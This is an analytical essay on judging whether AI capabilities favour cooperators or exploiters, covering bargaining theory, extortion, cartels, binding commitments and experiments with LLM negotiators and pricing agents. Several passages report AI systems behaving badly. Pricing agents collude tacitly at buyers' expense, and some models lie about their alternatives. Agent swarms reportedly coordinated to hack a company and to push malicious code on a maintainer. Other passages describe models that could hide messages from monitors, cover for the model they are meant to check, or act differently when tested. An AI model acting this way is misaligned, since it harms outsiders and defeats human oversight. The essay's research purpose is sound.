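The theorem also implies that even the most skilled hagglers can't beat the best procedure while their values stay private and the other assumptions hold. A capability that lets a party prove its value changes the problem, and different preferences might too. According to Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, the impossibility result depends on assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much it already has, and sufficiently risk-averse parties can trade efficiently.

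War poses the same puzzle at a larger scale. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that war is costly, so rational leaders should prefer some settlement to fighting. He argued that private information can still lead to war because leaders have reasons to misrepresent their strength and resolve.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. War is worth 30 to the proposer. To the responder it is worth 40 if the responder is strong and 10 if it is weak, and only the responder knows which. The proposer can offer 40, which the responder will always accept, and keep 60. Or it can offer 10, which a weak responder will accept, leaving the proposer with 90, but a strong responder will fight. The proposer does better by taking the risk whenever it thinks the responder is more likely weak than strong. The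 responder can't prevent this by claiming to be strong, because a weak responder would make the same claim.

Now suppose the proposer learns to detect the responder's strength, so that it offers 40 to strong responders and 10 to weak ones.

| Chance that the responder is weak | Can the proposer tell? | Chance of war | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 66 | 22 |
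| 60% | Yes | 0% | 78 | 22 |
| 40% | No | 0% | 60 | 40 |
| 40% | Yes | 0% | 72 | 28 |

In the top half of the table, the ability prevents every war, although the proposer gets the entire benefit. In the bottom half, a cautious proposer was already making offers generous enough to avoid war, so the ability only moves 12 points from the responder to the proposer. So whether a capability prevents failed bargains or only changes who wins them depends on how often bargains failed without it.

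Fearon's other main explanation is that parties may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. A country that is growing stronger would promise not to exploit its future strength, but it will have a reason to break that promise once it is strong, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now. Detecting the rising country's present intentions wouldn't help, because it may sincerely intend to keep its promise now and still break it later.

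He also considered stakes that nobody can divide, such as which prince sits on a throne, but found this explanation less compelling because countries can usually compensate the loser, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. An example from Clifton's essay on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, helps show why. Two countries could hold a lottery for an indivisible holy site, but the loser would have no reason to give up the site unless something bound it to honor the result.

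### Extorted agreements

Counting agreements has a more serious weakness than treating small and large deals alike, which is that a successful threat also produces an agreement.

John Nash's bargaining solution, a standard model of how rational parties divide a surplus, shows how. In this model, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each receives if they don't agree. If they can transfer payoffs freely, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains:

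payoff = own disagreement payoff + (surplus − sum of disagreement payoffs) / 2.

With a surplus of 10 and a disagreement point of (0, 0), each party gets 5. Suppose one party can credibly threaten that, if they don't agree, it will do something that lowers its own payoff by 1 and the other party's by 4. The disagreement point is now (−1, −4), so agreeing gains them 15 in total, which they split equally. The threatener gets −1 + 7.5 = 6.5 and its target gets −4 + 7.5 = 3.5. They still agree every time and the total is still 10, so the number of failed bargains doesn't change.

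The threatener has taken 1.5 from its target, measured from the disagreement point without threats. If gains are measured from the new disagreement point instead, the split looks fair because each party gains 7.5, and the surplus seems to have grown from 10 to 15.

The same calculation applies when the parties have nothing to trade. With a surplus of 0 and the same threat, the threatener gets 1.5 and the target gets −1.5. This is a protection racket, and every payment counts as a successful agreement. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out its threat, that counts as a bargaining failure, since both would have preferred the payment. A test that only rewarded fewer failures would therefore favor capabilities that make victims give in sooner.

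A single modification might make an agent better at both honest bargains and extorted ones. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggested in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI might change its own goals to become better at cooperating, bargaining, promising, threatening, and both resisting and engaging in blackmail. This would work only if others could at least partly observe those goals. An agent that came to value keeping its word for its own sake could make more believable promises. If it also stopped minding what it loses by carrying out its threats, the disagreement point in the example would become (0, −4), and its payoff would rise from 6.5 to 7.

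Gains should be measured from what each party would have without threats, but someone has to decide what that is. A natural candidate is what each would have if the two had never dealt with each other. By that standard, a supplier who says it will stop deliveries is only withdrawing a benefit. But a customer that has built a factory around those deliveries would be far worse off than if it had never met the supplier, and would probably call this a threat. A court can settle the matter by reading the contract, but countries often have no court that both accept, and AI agents acting for them would have the same problem.

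Another approach is to ask what each party would do if it couldn't influence the other. Nobody would spend 1 to inflict a loss of 4 if it changed nothing, so this rule excludes the threat above. But a factory that profits by dumping waste in a river would do it anyway, so the rule treats paying the factory to stop as honest trade. The rule also classes most punishments as threats, including those that uphold useful norms, because the punisher usually has to give something up to punish someone.

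In an experiment, the designer sets the starting point by deciding what the players get if they don't agree. Outside experiments, the parties will argue about the starting point, and an agent that can get its preferred one accepted already has bargaining power. It is probably sensible to state which starting point a result is based on and check whether another plausible one would reverse the result.

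### Bringing cooperators and exploiters back in

The number of failed bargains doesn't measure who benefits when fewer fail. In an invented example, cooperators fail to agree in 20% of their negotiations, while exploiters fail in 60% because partners distrust them. A new translation tool halves both rates. If each agreement splits a surplus of 10 equally, cooperators' average payoff rises from 4 to 4.5 and exploiters' rises from 2 to 3.5. The tool prevents half of the failed bargains, but on the agent reading it favors exploiters because their payoff rises more.

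An evaluator can restore the comparison by calculating surplus, chance of agreement and share separately for each type, before and after the capability arrives. The change in each type's expected payoff, measured from the point without threats, is the G of the agent reading. The three quantities also show how each type gained. Here exploiters gained only by completing more deals, since their share of each deal didn't change. If their share had also risen from 50% to 70%, their average payoff would have reached 4.9, and the extra 1.4 would have come from their partners.

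An evaluator who mainly wants to protect cooperators could also require that exploiters' share not rise. The translation tool would pass this stricter failure test even though exploiters gain more from the tool.

### Making failure less costly

The three-part formula assumes that failed talks cost nothing. If failure can hurt, the expected payoff has another term:

surplus × chance of agreement × share + chance of failure × payoff after failure.

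A capability can therefore help by making failures less harmful, even if it prevents none. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to do this, called a safe Pareto improvement. Two principals who delegate a negotiation jointly change their delegates' instructions so that neither principal ends up worse off than under the old instructions, no matter how the delegates would have played. The change is safe because the principals don't need to predict who would have won.

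Suppose two AI delegates reach a deal worth 5 to each principal 70% of the time. In the other 30%, they start a fight that costs each principal 4. Each principal's expected payoff is 3.5 − 1.2 = 2.3. The principals then agree to replace any fight with a symbolic one that costs each of them only 1, and they instruct their delegates to act as if it still cost 4. The delegates make the same demands, win the same shares and fail to reach a deal just as often, but each principal's expected payoff rises to 3.5 − 0.3 = 3.2.

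The benefit depends mostly on the instruction to treat the symbolic fight as real. If the delegates noticed that fighting now did little harm, they might demand more. If fights then became twice as common, each principal would expect only 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, less than at the start.

Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to threats. Clifton describes an AI system designed to respond to a threat of some harmless action, such as simulating clouds, as if it were a threat against what its overseer really values. A threatener can then extract the same concession by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody suffers if it carries out the threat. In the Nash example, the division would stay at 6.5 and 3.5, but the target's owner would no longer lose 4 if bargaining broke down.

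Replacing a harmful threat with a harmless one doesn't stop extortion. The target still gives in, and the threatener will switch only if it believes the harmless threat works equally well. But the stronger party may accept the switch because it leaves bargaining power unchanged. The benefit is less harm when bargaining fails, which a count of agreements would miss. According to Clifton, safe Pareto improvements act as a failsafe when two agents have made incompatible commitments, though Oesterheld and Conitzer's version needs agents that are very good at making commitments and disclosing information.

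### When capable agents still fail

Very capable agents might reach deals that benefit both sides by letting others inspect copies of themselves to reveal their private information, or by building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton gives several conditions under which they could still miss such deals.

Designing a more transparent successor may take so long that an agent would fall dangerously behind its rivals. Agents might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. Greater capability could then make failed bargains worse for a while, even if still more capability would eventually prevent them.

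Other obstacles may never go away. An agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that the only way to discover it is to run computationally demanding simulations, and it may be hard to verify that the agent has revealed everything. Revealing information can also be dangerous if it exposes a weakness. In theory, agents can avoid that danger by disclosing information only if the other side commits to a particular agreement, but this requires the ability both to disclose and to commit. Clifton warns that partial progress can make things worse, for example when more credible commitments lead agents to make more threats.

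Agents can also make incompatible commitments without hiding what they want. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 points, and each must commit to demanding either 7 or 3 before it sees the other's choice. If one demands 7 and the other 3, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 3, they get 5 each, and if both demand 7, they get nothing. An agent that thinks the other is more than 60% likely to demand 3 has a higher expected payoff from demanding 7. If both agents think this, they both demand 7 and the deal fails. Each has made its best choice given its beliefs, and making their commitments more credible wouldn't help. Clifton suggests that agents could add a fallback, such as a second round of bargaining if their first commitments clash.

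All of this assumes that both agents want to avoid conflict. A purely spiteful agent might prefer conflict to any settlement the other would accept, leaving no agreement to find. Clifton considers such extreme spite unlikely, but milder spite still narrows the range of deals both agents would accept. He notes that rewarding AI systems for beating their opponents during training could select for spite, because harming a rival improves an agent's relative score.

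### What negotiating language models do

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* measures agreement, surplus and share separately. In its simulated purchases, the buyer knows whether demand for a product will be high or low, but the seller doesn't. They exchange messages and offers for up to ten rounds to settle a quantity and a total payment. If they don't agree, both get zero. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations and compared the results with an equilibrium, which describes how ideal rational bargainers would behave.

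When each model played against itself, the agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available surplus. Failed talks accounted for about a quarter of the missing surplus. The agents lost most of it in completed deals, usually by choosing a poor quantity.

Some agreements were worse than no deal. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for each provider's flagship. Counting only agreements would record these contracts as successes.

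The agents were also slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. When the study discounted payoffs for each extra round, delay alone wasted 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on the two sides' discount rates, which were set in the prompts. A round between language models takes seconds, so the real loss could be far smaller unless each round has to wait for human approval.

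To see what a more capable negotiator changes, the study paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |

Replacing a GPT-5-mini buyer with GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share by about 10 points. Every mixed pair reached agreement, and the study found no detectable difference in efficiency between mixed and matched pairs (96.8% versus 96.1%). The stronger buyer therefore seems to have won more of the same surplus without preventing any failures. If the seller then upgrades too, the buyer's share falls to 37.9%, lower than before either upgraded.

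Across a wider range of capability, stronger models did create more value. Flagship models captured 98.9% of the surplus in self-play, while the weakest tier captured 91.0%. Replacing a very weak model may mostly help a buyer avoid bad contracts, while replacing a good model with a better one may mostly help the buyer take money from the seller, though the evidence for the second effect comes from only two models. The division of the surplus also may not be predictable from capability alone, since Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept just 27.3% when it sold to the other providers' flagships.

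Exchanging messages prevented some failed bargains and also changed how buyers and sellers split the gains. When agents could send only numerical offers, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and efficiency from 95.4% to 92.8%. Without messages, the buyer's average share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini bargained against itself, while results for two of Google's models shifted towards sellers.

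The discount rates in the prompts affected the division more than the choice of model did. The study's main experimental factors explained only 15% of the variation in shares, and the discount rates accounted for 90% of that explained variation. Individual negotiations therefore remained hard to predict.

In an older experiment, *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how models divide a surplus. They used a house sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. They ran 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models and compared the results with existing data on people. The median price among people was $230,000, which splits the surplus equally. The median for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini was $225,000, which gives the buyer the whole surplus. Models playing the seller often revealed their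 lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. This removes the private information that can make bargains fail, but a seller who gets nothing in return has little left to bargain with.

Shah and colleagues then changed each side's alternatives and time pressure. A party with a better alternative should get a better price, as in Nash's solution. But when GPT-4.1-nano had background information about the house, its median price was $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was in the strong position. They concluded that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models. Their evidence for this is weak because it comes from four small models from one company, and the larger gaps between model tiers in the supply-chain study are evidence against it. They also report prices rather than agreement rates, so their results help show who wins but not how often talks fail.

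Neither experiment gave the agents a way to harm each other if talks broke down. But some of the models in the house sale claimed to have alternatives they didn't have. GPT-o4-mini did this 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. A lie like this changes what the other side believes the disagreement point is. If a seller believes the buyer has another house that would leave the buyer $4,000 better off than buying nothing, Nash's solution lowers the price from $230,000 to $228,000, and the result looks like any other agreement.

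## Whose gains count, and across which situations?

The bargaining examples included payoffs only for the bargainers. Most real bargains also affect people who have no say in them, and agents that cooperate well with one another can gain by making those people worse off.

### A cartel from the inside and the outside

Suppose several sellers can make a product for 2 per unit, and buyers will take Q units in total at a price of 10 − Q. If the sellers compete, they push the price down to 2, sell 8 units and make no profit. The buyers value the first unit at almost 10 and the last at 2, so their consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, is 8 × 8 / 2 = 32. If the sellers collude, they maximize their total profit, (10 − Q − 2) × Q, by selling 4 units at a price of 6.

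| | Competition | Collusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 16 | +16 |
| Consumer surplus | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Total | 32 | 24 | −8 |

Sellers receive 16 of the 24 that buyers lose. The other 8 goes to no one, because buyers go without four units that were each worth more to them than the 2 it cost to make.

For the sellers, this is close to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two sellers who keep the agreement get 8 each. A seller who secretly charges slightly less than 6 takes nearly all of the 16, but both get nothing in the price war that follows. By the earlier formula, the agreement can last if the sellers' patience is at least (16 − 8) / (16 − 0), or 0.5. If better monitoring of rivals' prices cut the gain from a secret discount from 16 to 12, the threshold would fall to one third. On the action reading, that monitoring favors cooperation if only the sellers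 count. The seller who cheats on the cartel is the exploiter in this game, but buyers benefit from the cheating.

### Exclusion and collusion

Dafoe and colleagues call the agents who work together the cooperating set, and describe how it can harm those it excludes. Groups often cooperate to transfer wealth to themselves instead of producing more of it, and greater unity in one country can endanger its rivals. They also mention that cryptocurrencies, the dark web and the reputation systems that go with them help criminals cooperate. This complicates the earlier result that a rating system makes cheap talk favor honest speakers, because on an illegal market the honest speakers it favors are drug dealers.

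The other harm is collusion, which undermines competition that benefits society. Competition rewards effort, reveals private information and directs resources to where they are most useful. Societies therefore forbid some forms of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam or firms agreeing on prices.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion as one of three basic ways groups of AI systems can fail. In the other two, miscoordination and conflict, agents fail to cooperate when they should. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. It needn't involve intent, explicit communication or breaking the law. It can arise even if no developer wants it, because the systems may learn that colluding benefits them.

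The problem also extends beyond markets. Several AI safety methods have one system check another, and they rely on the two not colluding. Hammond and colleagues warn that models might hide messages to each other inside ordinary text. A monitor that covered for the model it was meant to check would look like an excellent cooperator in a two-player test.

Agents have already cooperated against outsiders. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. In another case, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Both groups would have scored high on a measure of how well their members worked together.

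### What pricing agents do

Pricing software offers the best evidence on collusion, because researchers can measure what outsiders lose. Starting in 2017, many German gas stations adopted algorithms that adjust their prices automatically. According to Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one. In the two-station markets, margins rose only when both stations had adopted the software, so an evaluator who looked only at cases where one had adopted it would have missed the increase.

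*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models also charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Prices were higher when the experimenters inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning and reran the game from that point. Fear of retaliation supports mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way.

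In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how patient the sellers were. The sellers were agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1, and they set prices repeatedly without knowing the demand function. The researchers instructed some agents to maximize profit over a long horizon and others to consider only the short term.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
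|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patience and good information about others usually help cooperation, and here they help sellers collude at buyers' expense. The results for four and five sellers fit the cartel example, where each of n sellers gets 16/n by colluding and almost 16 by cheating, so the patience needed is 1 − 1/n. It rises from 0.5 with two sellers to 0.8 with five. The 36% for three sellers doesn't fit as well, though Keppo and colleagues report that three agents took much longer than two to settle on a price.

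Most earlier experiments gave every seller the same algorithm. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put cheap models from four companies into markets with four sellers, with reasoning off or at a minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods each. Lee measured what share of a perfect monopoly's extra profit the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79%, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, and four of a DeepSeek model 24%.

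When sellers fail to cooperate, buyers benefit only if the sellers compete instead. Four copies of GPT-5 Nano captured none of the gains from cooperation, but their prices drifted above the level that would maximize a monopolist's profit, so both sellers and buyers did badly.

Outsiders face similar stakes in Lee's market and in the cartel example. Fewer than 2% of potential customers buy nothing at the competitive price of 1.33, compared with about 24% at the monopoly price of 2.05. By the standard surplus formula for this kind of demand, the higher price gives the four sellers 0.48 more per potential customer in each period and costs buyers 0.66.

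These are laboratory markets with small or cheap models, so the percentages probably won't apply to real markets. The experiments do show that sellers can collude without exchanging messages or being instructed to. Buyers can also be harmed without rival sellers acting together. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. A test that searched for agreements would miss this harm because the platform and sellers never make one.

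Telling agents not to collude may not be enough to stop them. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which external enforcement reduced collusion between models but a prohibition in the prompt did not. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion.

### Must a cooperator treat everyone well?

One way to deal with cartels is to count an agent as a cooperator only if it acts well towards everyone its actions affect. The colluding sellers would then be exploiters, because they gain at the buyers' expense.

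This works badly if acting well means leaving nobody worse off. Suppose a new seller enters the market and breaks the cartel. Buyers gain 24, but the old sellers lose 16, so the newcomer fails the test just as the cartel did. Any shop that wins customers from the shop next door would fail it too. Almost every agent in a competitive economy would count as an exploiter, and we would learn nothing from comparing exploiters with cooperators.

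A weaker requirement, which economists call the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, is that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. When competition replaces the cartel, buyers could give the sellers the 16 they lost and still be 8 ahead. When the cartel replaces competition, the sellers gain only 16, which can't cover the buyers' loss of 24. So the newcomer passes and the cartel fails, which seems right. The criterion assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, but that matters little here, since the result would change only if a seller's point counted more than 1.5 times as much as a buyer's.

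But the requirement doesn't help the losers if nobody actually compensates them. An agent could meet it by taking 10 from a poor stranger whenever its partners gained 11. Agents also often can't tell whom their actions will affect, so if a type were defined by how an agent treats everybody, it would be very hard to observe which agents belong to it.

It is probably better to define cooperators by how they treat the parties they deal with, and to report the effects on outsiders separately. For a tool that helped competing sellers form the cartel, the report would show +16 for the sellers and −24 for the buyers. An evaluator could then reject the tool without arguing that the sellers failed to cooperate. Someone still has to decide which outsiders to count, which is easy for a market with known buyers and much harder for a military alliance.

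### How many cooperators there are

Even if everyone agrees on who counts as a cooperator, the result can depend on how common cooperators are, as it did for persuasiveness in the model of constrained maximizers. The simplest case needs only one variable. Suppose a capability gives a cooperator 2 whenever it meets another cooperator and nothing otherwise, while an exploiter gains 1 from every meeting. If agents meet at random and a share r of them are cooperators, then

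G(cooperators) = 2r and G(exploiters) = 1.

The capability favors cooperators when r is above one half. When 60% of the population are cooperators, they gain 1.2 per meeting while exploiters gain 1. At 40%, cooperators gain only 0.8. If agents tend to copy whichever type gains more, a population that starts with 55% cooperators will move towards all cooperators, and one that starts with 45% will move towards all exploiters. Releasing the capability a little too early, while cooperators are still just under half the population, could therefore have a lasting effect.

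An overall share can hide this. If two online marketplaces are the same size, and one has 90% cooperators while the other has 30%, then 60% of all agents are cooperators and the capability appears to favor them. But in the second marketplace cooperators gain 0.6 and exploiters gain 1, so a regulator of that marketplace should conclude that the capability favors exploiters there.

It also matters whether agents can choose whom they meet. If cooperators find each other in a fifth of their meetings and meet others at random in the rest, they come out ahead once r exceeds 0.375 instead of 0.5. If they find each other in half of their meetings, they come out ahead however rare they are. The drawback is again exclusion, because an honest newcomer whom nobody recognizes may struggle to be accepted.

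Lee's mixed markets show how much a group's composition can matter. Combining models didn't reduce collusion in general. Markets with Gemini sellers were more collusive than the same models' single-model markets would suggest, because Gemini opened with the highest prices. Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down, so markets with Claude sellers were less collusive. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling. Claude's 79% and Gemini's 72% alone wouldn't have been enough to predict these results.

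The models that did most to raise prices did not profit most. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini held the price up while the other sellers charged a few cents less, and once a market had settled, it responded to only about one in five new undercuts. If Gemini counts as a cooperator, at least towards the other sellers, its cooperation benefited them more than it benefited Gemini.

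A cartel can survive differences between its agents. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a patient language model with a Q-learning agent, an older type of algorithm, left prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level, because neither could interpret the other's signals. But when they paired a larger language model with a smaller one, the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, which kept prices 21% above the competitive level.

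### What "robustly" could mean

The Cooperative AI Foundation's definition of cooperative capabilities requires gains in social welfare across "a wide range of environments", and Clifton and Martin wanted skills that improve it "robustly". Neither phrase includes a rule for combining a good result in one situation with a bad result in another. The table shows invented effects of three capabilities on total welfare in ten equally likely situations.

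| Capability | Effects | Situations improved | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +3 in eight, −15 in two | 80% | −0.6 | −15 |
| Translation | +1 in six, −0.5 in four | 60% | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Treaty drafting | +10 in two, −1 in eight | 20% | +1.2 | −1 |

Persuasion favors cooperators in the most situations, treaty drafting favors them most on average, and translation has the least bad worst case. Any of the three could be the most robust capability on the list, depending on how we define "robust."

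Counting the situations that a capability improves ignores the size of the effects, though counting is easy and the phrase "a wide range" suggests it. Persuasion could improve four situations out of five and still make people worse off on average. Hammond and colleagues report a real count of this kind from GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. The rate doesn't measure how bad each collapse was.

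An average takes the size of gains and losses into account, but it requires a weight for each situation. Persuasion averages −0.6 if the two harmful situations make up a fifth of all interactions, zero if they make up a sixth, and +2.82 if they make up one in a hundred. A benchmark designer could also raise the average to +1.2 by adding ten more situations in which persuasion gives +3, for a total of twenty, without making persuasion any less dangerous.

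The same problem arises with pricing agents. Keppo and colleagues argue that real sellers differ in patience and data, which would make the 7% and 10% results more typical than the 22%. But if most sellers buy the same software from one company, the highest figures deserve more weight.

Judging a capability by its worst case avoids the need for weights. But this standard is very demanding, because for almost any capability someone can think of a situation in which it does harm, so the verdict depends on how imaginative the evaluator is. A worst-case limit makes most sense for losses that nobody could reverse.

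A fourth possibility is that the average should stay positive when the weights change within reason, which seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "robustly". Translation does well by this test, since its harmful situations could grow from 40% to two thirds of all interactions before the average reached zero. Treaty drafting stays positive as long as its useful situations make up more than one in eleven interactions. Persuasion's average falls from +1.2 to −2.4 as the harmful share rises from 10% to 30%, so an evaluator who isn't sure of that share can't call it robustly good or bad.

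All of this also applies to the gap between cooperators' and exploiters' gains. "Cooperators gain more in most situations" and "cooperators gain more on average" are different claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against the other.

### From simple games to properties of agents

Weights don't help if the tested situations are unlike the ones where people deploy agents. Cecilia Elena Tilli raised this objection in the Cooperative AI Foundation's November 2025 essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She thinks experiments with toy games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings.

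Tilli gives several reasons. Results from very simple games are hard to generalize, while in complex games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models react strongly to how a game is worded, and their training data probably includes the classic games. They may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Finally, she wrote that current models weren't very strategic, so a model might cooperate only because it hadn't worked out how to profit from defecting. Such cooperation would be falsely reassuring about safety, and GPT-4o's contributions to the one-round public goods game may be an example of it.

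The point about strategic ability has become outdated fastest. Tilli supported it with work from 2024, and the coordinated attacks Anderson describes suggest that newer agents pursue goals more persistently. This makes accidental cooperation less of a worry, but agents that are better at strategy may also be better at noticing when someone is testing them.

Tilli proposes studying individual properties of agents instead of whole scenarios. Some studies would examine how a property affects the outcomes of interactions. For example, language models managed shared resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Other studies would measure how strongly a particular agent has the property. Testing one property through many tasks would make the results depend less on the wording of any single game, and some of those tasks might be harder for agents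 to recognize as tests.

Her list has 27 properties in five groups: motivation, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, norms, and strategy. She makes no claim about which are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and on where people use it. The list therefore doesn't sort capabilities into those that favor cooperators and those that favor exploiters, though it would give researchers something more precise to sort.

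One of the properties, impartiality, bears directly on outsiders because it concerns whether an agent cooperates better with some counterparties than with others when the difference is irrelevant to cooperation. The forum version, *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, gives humans versus AIs as an example. A test of impartiality would expose an agent that dealt fairly only with copies of itself, but not a cartel that welcomed every seller, human or machine, because the buyers have no part in the price agreement. To detect such a cartel, researchers would need to test something closer to the property Tilli lists as altruism, which includes whether an agent aims for higher social welfare.

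Tilli acknowledges that the main uncertainty is how much depends on specifying the properties correctly. If researchers overlook or misdefine an important one, their earlier results might become obsolete. She also notes that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. She therefore still sees a use for simulated scenarios, to check whether agents with known properties produce the outcomes researchers predicted.

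The version for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*. Its abstract keeps the central argument but narrows the target from "entire scenarios" to "canonical scenarios from game theory". It also adds a distinction between individual properties, which researchers can observe in an agent on its own, and interactive properties, which appear only in relation to other agents.

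That addition partly answers a more general objection. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that inspecting agents one at a time misses what they will do as a population, since an agent that would never deceive anyone on its own may join a group that deceives collectively. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model of agents that exchange messages, in which the safety of a system doesn't follow from the safety of its members.

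Properties can also interact within a single agent. Suppose the ability to make credible statements adds 1 to a partner's payoff, and the ability to threaten harm changes nothing because nobody believes the threats. An agent with both abilities can make credible threats, which might lower its partner's payoff by 4 (these numbers are also invented). A researcher who tested each property separately would predict a gain of 1. With 27 properties, there are 351 pairs to check, even without considering which agents will meet. Simulations could help find the pairs that matter, provided they include the people outside the bargain.

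## How does the ability to make binding commitments fare under each reading?

The ability to make binding commitments is a good test case because it can support both promises and threats, and its effects in small games are easy to calculate. A commitment is binding if the party that makes it can't break it later or would lose too much by breaking it. It is unilateral if one party can bind itself without anyone else's consent, as a general does by burning the army's boats. It is multilateral if it takes effect only once every party has accepted it, like a contract. Either kind can be conditional, meaning that what a party must do depends on what others do.

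Conditional promises can make unilateral and multilateral commitments hard to tell apart. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state passes its own law promising its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but the promise becomes binding only once enough other states have made the same one.

### Equal and unequal terms in the Prisoner's Dilemma

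Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma once, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Without commitment, both defect and get 1. An unconditional commitment doesn't help the player who makes it. If that player commits to cooperating, the other defects and gets 5, leaving the first with 0. If that player commits to defecting, both still get 1.

Now let one player, the committer, visibly bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does. The responder can get 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so it cooperates and both get 3.

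The committer can also offer worse terms. Suppose it binds itself to cooperate with probability q if the responder cooperates, and to defect otherwise. By cooperating, the responder expects

3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q,

and by defecting it still gets 1. Cooperating is therefore better for the responder whenever q is above one third. The committer then expects

3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q,

so it wants the lowest q that the responder will accept. If q is 0.4, the committer gets 4.2 and the responder gets 1.2. At exactly one third, the committer would get 4.33 and the responder would get 1 whatever it did.

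Compared with no commitment, each player gains 2 under the equal rule, while under the 40% rule the committer gains 3.2 and the responder 0.2. As with extortion in repeated play, the responder ends up slightly better off than under mutual defection and gains nothing by refusing, because the committer can't change its offer.

This makes the action reading harder to apply than it looks. Extortion works by making the victim's cooperation worthwhile, so an evaluator who counted only the responder's moves would conclude that the 40% rule favors cooperation. Under that rule, cooperating yields 1.2 instead of 0, while defecting still yields 1. The evaluator therefore has to classify the rules that players commit to, counting the equal rule as cooperative and the 40% rule as exploitative.

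### Throwing out the steering wheel

In Chicken, commitment can destroy value as well as create it. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that each driver gets 3 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Suppose also that drivers are cautious and normally both yield.

If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other can yield and get 1 or crash and get 0. The second driver yields, so the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. The total is still 6, so the commitment only moves 2 points from one driver to the other. If both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, both get 0. In that case, general adoption leaves each driver 3 worse off than if nobody could commit, and the coercive gains don't cancel out in the way Dafoe and colleagues hoped they mostly would.

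A cooperative driver could instead commit to yield if the other driver yields and to drive on otherwise. The other driver then gets 3 by yielding and 0 by driving on, so both yield. Cautious drivers already get this result without the commitment. The commitment protects the driver who makes it against anyone who hasn't committed yet, but it causes a crash with anyone who has already thrown out the wheel.

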